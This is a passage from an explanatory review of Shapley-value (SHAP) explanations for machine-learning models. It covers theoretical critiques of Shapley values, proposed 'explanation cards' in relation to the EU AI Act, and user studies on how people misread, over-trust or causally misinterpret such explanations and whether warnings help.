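So the signs usually help, though not always. The share of functions with a problem is also higher than the share of cases with one, and users see individual cases. Unlike trained models, most of these functions are arbitrary patterns full of interactions, so the counts do not support the claim by Marques-Silva and Huang that using Shapley values in high-risk settings will "inevitably" mislead people.

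The objection also applies beyond four yes-or-no features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with any number of yes-or-no variables can have this fault. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extend the result to other kinds of features and to more than two classes. They also show that if you flip a prediction by changing as few features as possible, you never need to change an irrelevant one.

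This matters more to a reader who wants to know what to change than to one who wants to know how each value moved the expected output on average, which the +0.172 correctly gives. The critics have not abandoned Shapley's formula. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé reject the existing definitions and software but propose a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids the faults they had reported. A simple rule of this general kind makes a coalition worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the tree above, the first feature would then get 0 and the others ⅓ each. They still regard current practice as unsound, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls the use of Shapley values a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

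### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues' 2026 remedy keeps the standard Shapley values and makes the provider responsible for stating what a user may conclude from them. An explanation card combines an explanation with checks on the model and a few sentences on how to read the result. For the doctor, the provider would prepare it as follows:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to this one and report the range of each feature among them.
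2. Plot the attributions of these patients for each feature and draw a smooth line through them.
3. Take each of the 50 patients, vary the feature while keeping the others fixed, and record the model's predictions.
4. Shift each of these curves so that it passes through that patient's dot, and draw dotted lines along the highest and lowest of them.

If the dotted lines are close together, the smooth line roughly shows how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the plot cannot be related to the model's behaviour, and the extrapolation and monotonicity inferences are invalid. For the product model, a card for a region containing (1, 1) and (1, −1) would have dotted lines at least as far apart as −1.5 and +1.5 when the first feature is 2. There is no numerical cut-off for "too far apart", so this is a matter of judgement.

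The useful part of this card comes from changing inputs and rerunning the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The Shapley values mostly supply the starting points for the curves. The checks cover only the 50 patients, whereas the theorem about stable attributions requires stability throughout the region, which can be wide. In one example, the region contains men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325 mg/dl.

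Günther and colleagues also made a card for counterfactual explanations, which give a rejected applicant a change that would have led to approval. The card's advice is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). According to the card, this advice still holds if the applicant saves more, as long as they don't open a checking account, but it might not if they change jobs. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that this card is much easier to follow than the SHAP card.

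They connect the cards to the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the professional users, such as the doctor, and the provider's instructions must give them the information they need to interpret the output. Günther and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment set the application dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, who could use the provider's card to write one.

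In 2025 they had found it hard to imagine that explanations of this kind, in their current form, could be appropriate under the Act. They claim only that the cards "could help" to meet Article 13. In practice, providers will rely on technical standards that the European standards bodies are still writing, and those who follow the standards will be presumed to comply.

Günther and colleagues have not tested whether the cards reduce users' misreadings. They also leave to future work which conclusions people actually draw from explanations, so the doctor's three inferences are plausible guesses.

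## How people read Shapley explanations and how far they trust them

Günther and colleagues could only guess what a doctor would conclude from an attribution for age. Other researchers have shown explanations to people and recorded what they concluded. Some participants thought they understood a model when they could hardly predict its output, some mistook the factors behind a model's prediction for causes in the world, and some trusted a prediction more because it came with an explanation. These mistakes can occur separately. For example, a borrower who reads a lender's attributions correctly may still trust the score more than its accuracy warrants.

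Several of the experiments used explanations other than Shapley values, such as heat maps or statements about what would have changed a decision. Their results apply to Shapley values only if people read both kinds of explanation in similar ways, which is more likely for feature importance charts than for the other kinds.

### Thinking one understands the model

People overrate how well they understand things like bicycles and crossbows, and they lower their ratings when asked to explain how those things work. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP values produce it.

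Participants in the study played private lenders on a crowd-lending site, where a random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. They saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Red cells marked features that pushed the prediction up from the average of 32%, and blue cells marked features that pushed it down. Participants could also look at other requests, or invent one and see what the model predicted for it. Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features.

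| Average self-rating after | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output in eight cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many of the eight they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group got 2.85 of the eight cases right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Making the predictions did not lower the average rating in either group, but seeing the results clearly lowered it in both, so people apparently had not noticed while predicting that they were doing little better than guessing. In the moderated group, whose members spent far longer on the task, writing an explanation had already lowered ratings by even more.

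The SHAP values account for only part of this overconfidence, since the online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any. Nobody took the prediction test without SHAP values, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the values helped. The test was also harder than it looks, because participants had to work out a whole model from explanations of single cases, and even exact attributions may not contain enough information to do that for a random forest.

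Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more accurate explanations help people predict an AI's answers. The 200 participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Each curve came with a heat map meant to mark that stretch. For a quarter of the participants, the heat map covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

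| Overlap with the right stretch | Predictions right (chance is 50%) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than with a fully correct heat map. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With the fully correct heat map, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could say what the AI was detecting. It is unclear why a correct explanation helped some people a lot and others hardly at all.

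People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy did. With the fully correct heat map, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, where predictions were close to chance, 37% still agreed. Across all participants, these ratings were only weakly related to how well people predicted, which is a good reason to distrust studies that measure understanding by asking people whether they understand.

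This test was much cleaner than most, but far from a Shapley chart for a loan. The AI followed one simple rule and was always right, so a heat map that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Baer and colleagues point out that a real model can learn a false pattern, and an explanation that describes the model correctly can then mislead people about the task. They suggest varying correctness about the model and correctness about the task separately, which would test the manager's situation in the subscription example.

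### Answering questions the explanation leaves open

In the experiments so far, people failed to predict a model's behavior. They may also misjudge what they can infer from an explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people in the United Kingdom four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two.

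One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. When people were given a statement they could check against this chart, 68% judged it correctly. They did much worse on statements they could not judge from the explanation, such as the claim that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer for the bar chart was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not in which direction. People did best on these statements with counterfactual explanations, but only 39% recognised that they could not tell. They did significantly worse with the bar chart, and those who wrongly drew a conclusion from it were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't.

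The importance scores came from a logistic regression's coefficients or a decision tree's splits. They described the whole model, whereas a Shapley attribution describes one prediction. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. Although the scenario was medical, the participants were laypeople, so the results provide little evidence about clinicians.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a neural network to score applications for a higher credit-card limit from six features. In interviews, nine people without machine-learning training looked at a SHAP chart for one applicant. All nine could say which features had contributed most and whether a feature had pushed the score up or down. Four also took the chart as evidence of what would happen if a feature changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values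 must be low and the applicant should increase them.

That inference fails for a product of two features. The doctor in Günther and colleagues' example reasons from attribution to change in much the same way, so their guess about what readers do seems to have been fair.

In the online part of the study, 54 people saw SHAP charts for two practice applicants, with a brief note on what the chart shows. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants, and "cannot tell from this explanation" was always an option. Their accuracy was 67.6% on the four questions the chart could answer and 28.7% on the six it could not. Some of the gap may arise because people who fill in surveys usually expect a question to have an answer.

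Even the questions that Xuan and colleagues scored as answerable can be ambiguous. They counted it as correct to read from the chart which two features had the biggest impact on a score, but the chart shows this only if "impact" means the size of the Shapley value. In the small decision tree that Marques-Silva and Huang analysed, the largest attribution went to the only feature that could change without changing the prediction. Under this scoring, a participant who named that feature would have been marked correct.

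The correct way to read a Shapley chart also depends on the value function, since a chart for the lending example could show education at either 0.4 or 0. None of the experiments described here compared readers of observational values with readers of interventional values. A researcher could easily do this by showing two groups the same predictions with different attributions, then asking both whether the formula uses education and whether educated people tend to score higher. People rarely answered "cannot tell" in the existing experiments, so many in each group would probably get one of the questions wrong without hesitating, but this is a guess.

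Professionals make mistakes too. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists, all aged 21 to 30, explore *Titanic* passenger data using a model that predicted survival, SHAP plots and a tutorial. The researchers used an AI literacy test and an interview to classify 12 of them as experts and 11 as novices.

The novices treated SHAP as the truth about the data. They studied the plots closely and went back to them before answering questions, but did not check them by other means. The experts read one or two plots, skimmed the rest and preferred to write their own code. In a ten-question quiz on the model and its explanations, the novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. That gap is about one standard error for groups this small, so it may be chance. Both groups rated their confidence at around 6 out of 7.

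Even experts were confused about what a Shapley value is. One wondered whether an attribution of −0.86 was a slope, which it is not, though the two can coincide. Several experts blamed SHAP for strange results caused by the data or the model, and only two distinguished between these sources of error. Earlier work had mostly found that people trusted the explanations too much. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took such plots at face value. The experts in 2026 were more sceptical, but some of their scepticism was misplaced and led them to ignore plots that could have revealed a real problem with the model.

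### Taking attributions for causes

The novices in that study readily used the plots to explain why passengers had lived or died. One said that passengers with expensive tickets probably survived because they were in safer parts of the ship with more boats. Another supposed that older passengers had failed to reach a lifeboat. These accounts may well be true, but the plots showed only what the model had learned to associate with survival. Beginners aren't the only ones who do this, as the review of business research found the same habit in published papers.

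Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this question directly in two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, 93 people advised a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, including a higher degree, hours of sleep, an office plant and a rented penthouse. A second group also learned that an AI had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned this too and saw an explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

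Everyone then rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they expected people with each factor to earn more and whether they would advise Tom to acquire it in order to earn more. Asking both questions is a good design because it separates prediction from causation. Renting a penthouse is a sign of a high salary but doesn't cause one. Because one group saw the prediction without explanations, the study could also separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of knowing that an AI used the factor.

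In Tešić and Hahn's experiment, an AI's explanations made people more likely to treat the factors as causes in the real world. The researchers had made up both the factors and the explanations, so the explanations gave no evidence about what would raise Tom's salary.

How far this applies to SHAP is uncertain. A sentence that begins "If Tom had owned an office plant" describes a change in Tom's life, which invites readers to think causally. A SHAP chart shows only a number next to each feature's name, so readers have to make the causal inference themselves. The *Titanic* novices did so without much prompting, but they were thinking aloud for an interviewer, which encourages people to explain things.

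The best evidence from real work comes from *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment at six job centres of a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor there must rate the risk that they will still be out of work a year later. Between October 2019 and June 2020, a tree-based model suggested a rating of low, medium or high, which counsellors could keep or change. At three centres, 79 counsellors saw the suggestion together with the six features that contributed most according to SHAP. At the other three, 77 counsellors saw only the suggestion and its score. The researchers checked the final ratings against data collected in December 2021 on who had stayed unemployed.

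The researchers were interested in features on which the model and the counsellors disagreed, mainly college education. The model tended to give graduates a higher risk, while counsellors who had not seen SHAP tended to lower graduates' ratings. The researchers therefore compared cases in which SHAP listed college education with cases in which it did not, using the 5,728 people the model had put at high risk. At the centres without SHAP, they counted a case as listing college education if SHAP would have listed it.

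SHAP lowered the accuracy of the final rating by about 3.5 percentage points when college education was not on the list, and by about 14 points when it was. Their second regression also separates the ratings that counsellors kept from those they changed. Adding up its coefficients gives these estimates of what SHAP did:

| Case | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
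|---|---|---|
| College not listed, rating kept | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| College not listed, rating changed | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| College listed, rating kept | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| College listed, rating changed | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the damage came when the counsellors overruled the model in cases where the list included college education. Wan and colleagues believe that the conflict drew the counsellors' attention to college education and away from other features that mattered, and that the counsellors gave it too much weight as a cause.

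The drop in accuracy is fairly convincing, but the causal part of the explanation is less so, because the researchers did not ask the counsellors what they thought caused unemployment. They inferred those beliefs from the ratings the counsellors changed, pooled across all counsellors, and distraction alone could produce the same numbers.

The counsellors and the model may not have disagreed. A degree could help a given person find work even if, among registered people who have similar values on the model's 94 other features, graduates stay unemployed for longer. This resembles the breakfast example. A counsellor who read the listed features as causes would see a contradiction where there was none.

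The design has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups, three to each, so differences between the centres could be mistaken for effects of SHAP. Comparing cases with and without college education within the same centres reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The counsellors decided whether to change a rating after they had seen the explanation, so the rows of the table compare different kinds of decision. The study period also included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed who found work. Wan and colleagues accept that in other settings the human's belief could be a better guide than the model, and that a conflict between the two could then improve decisions.

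### Trusting a prediction because it comes with reasons

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied trust at the same job centres by analysing how confident the counsellors felt in their final ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first estimated which features the counsellors themselves relied on, such as a person's age and whether they received a social integration subsidy. They then counted how many of these were among the six features that SHAP listed.

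When the SHAP explanation shared at least four features with the counsellors' own reasons, it raised their confidence by 0.28 points relative to cases with no shared features. The difference shrank to 0.08 when the comparison group included cases with one shared feature, and to 0.03 when it included cases with two. The counsellors trusted a rating more when the explanation resembled their own reasoning. Nothing suggests that SHAP made them more confident in general. When few or no features matched, the explanation seems, if anything, to have lowered their confidence.

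A match between a model's reasons and a person's is poor evidence that a prediction is right, as the sepsis and mortgage examples showed. The researchers' way of measuring the match was also flawed. They inferred the counsellors' reasons from final ratings, which the counsellors gave after seeing the model's suggestion, so some of those reasons may have come from the model.

An older experiment shows that a list of reasons can lead people to trust a bad model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for bail decisions out of if-then rules, some of which used race and gender. They then used an algorithm to search for a second set of rules that matched the classifier's decisions as closely as possible, left out race and gender, and included features that experts consider proper, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. This can work because the permitted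 features together carry much of the information in the forbidden ones. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when shown the substitute rules as when shown the real ones.

The study compared two sets of rules, so the figure measures the effect of hiding race and gender, not the effect of adding an explanation to a bare prediction. The rules were not Shapley values either. But the experts apparently judged the classifier by which features were on the list, and an accurate attribution can win the same undeserved trust if it gives a sensitive feature little credit, as the interventional value did for sex in Frye and colleagues' second census network.

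Other experiments on trust have had conflicting results. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and studies in which people trusted an AI more after seeing incorrect explanations. Others found that nonsensical explanations reduced trust. In a bird identification experiment, incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

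There is also evidence that explanations can reduce over-trust. Naqvi and colleagues cite research in which over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the task, the clarity of the explanation and what people stood to gain. Well-designed explanations helped by making the AI's answer easier to check. If a program adds up a bill and shows each step, a customer who suspects a mistake can find it quickly. Without the steps, the customer would have to redo the whole sum and may simply accept the total.

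A Shapley attribution seldom helps a reader check whether a prediction is correct. Learning that income added 80 points to a credit score, for example, does not make it easier to check whether the applicant will repay. But an attribution can sometimes reveal that a model relies on something absurd, such as a hospital's markings on an X-ray, and a reader who notices this will rightly trust the model less.

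But that works only if what looks absurd is really an error, and the credit for breakfast in the diabetes example was not. At the job centres, a college degree must have looked like a strange reason to expect long unemployment, and the counsellors who overruled the model in those cases did worse than they would have without the explanation. They were not over-trusting the model, and a warning against over-trust would probably have made things worse. Whether an explanation helps people catch errors therefore depends heavily on whether they know enough to recognise one, and the job centres gave counsellors no feedback on how their earlier ratings had turned out.

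### Whether warnings help

In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn found that telling people that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causal relationships, weakened the effect of the explanations on people's causal beliefs. This is encouraging for such a simple remedy, but readers given a general reminder must still work out which conclusions are unsafe. A reader may accept that correlation is not causation and still see no reason to doubt that a higher income on the form would raise the score, because that claim is about the model.

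Xuan and colleagues tried more specific warnings. Participants had to ask a chatbot at least five questions about each of the two practice applicants. If the SHAP chart could not answer a question, the chatbot said so and explained why. It did this for one group of 53 people, and for another group of 51 it also gave a different explanation that did answer the question. The researchers took the chatbot away before the test, so the scores reflect what people had learned about the chart.

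| What people had besides the chart | Right when the chart gave the answer | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what it shows | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| A chatbot that explained its limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| The same, with a further explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The groups with a chatbot spent an average of about 16 minutes on the study and the group with the note about 10, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice. The chatbot groups were also told repeatedly that the chart could not answer their questions, which might have taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often regardless of the question. That alone should have made them do worse on the questions that the chart did answer, but they did better.

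By a language model's rough count, about three-quarters of the questions people asked were requests for information that the explanation they saw could not provide. The count covers both the SHAP chart and another type of chart in the study, which shows how a prediction changes as one feature varies. For the SHAP chart, the most common of these questions was what the applicant could change to get a better score. People who had learned only about the chart's limits rated it as less detailed than people who had read the brief note. That may be the right reaction, since the chart leaves out information people wanted.

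Giving people more information without a warning did not work as well. In the interviews, participants saw three kinds of explanation side by side, which together answered every question. Many stuck to the one they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already thought, or ignored them if they didn't fit. An earlier version of the chatbot, which gave the right explanation without pointing out the error in the original inference, also left many misunderstandings uncorrected.

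Even with the most successful version, people got about a third of the unanswerable questions wrong minutes after the practice session. That version required them to question a chatbot about a loan that was not theirs. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose would also state which conclusions are safe, but a busy doctor would have to read them unprompted. These experiments tested what people said about an explanation and about Tom's prospects, not whether a warning improves decisions at work. The job counsellors had all attended a presentation on their system, with time for questions, before the pilot began. Wan and colleagues recommend also telling counsellors why a model might link a college degree to long unemployment.
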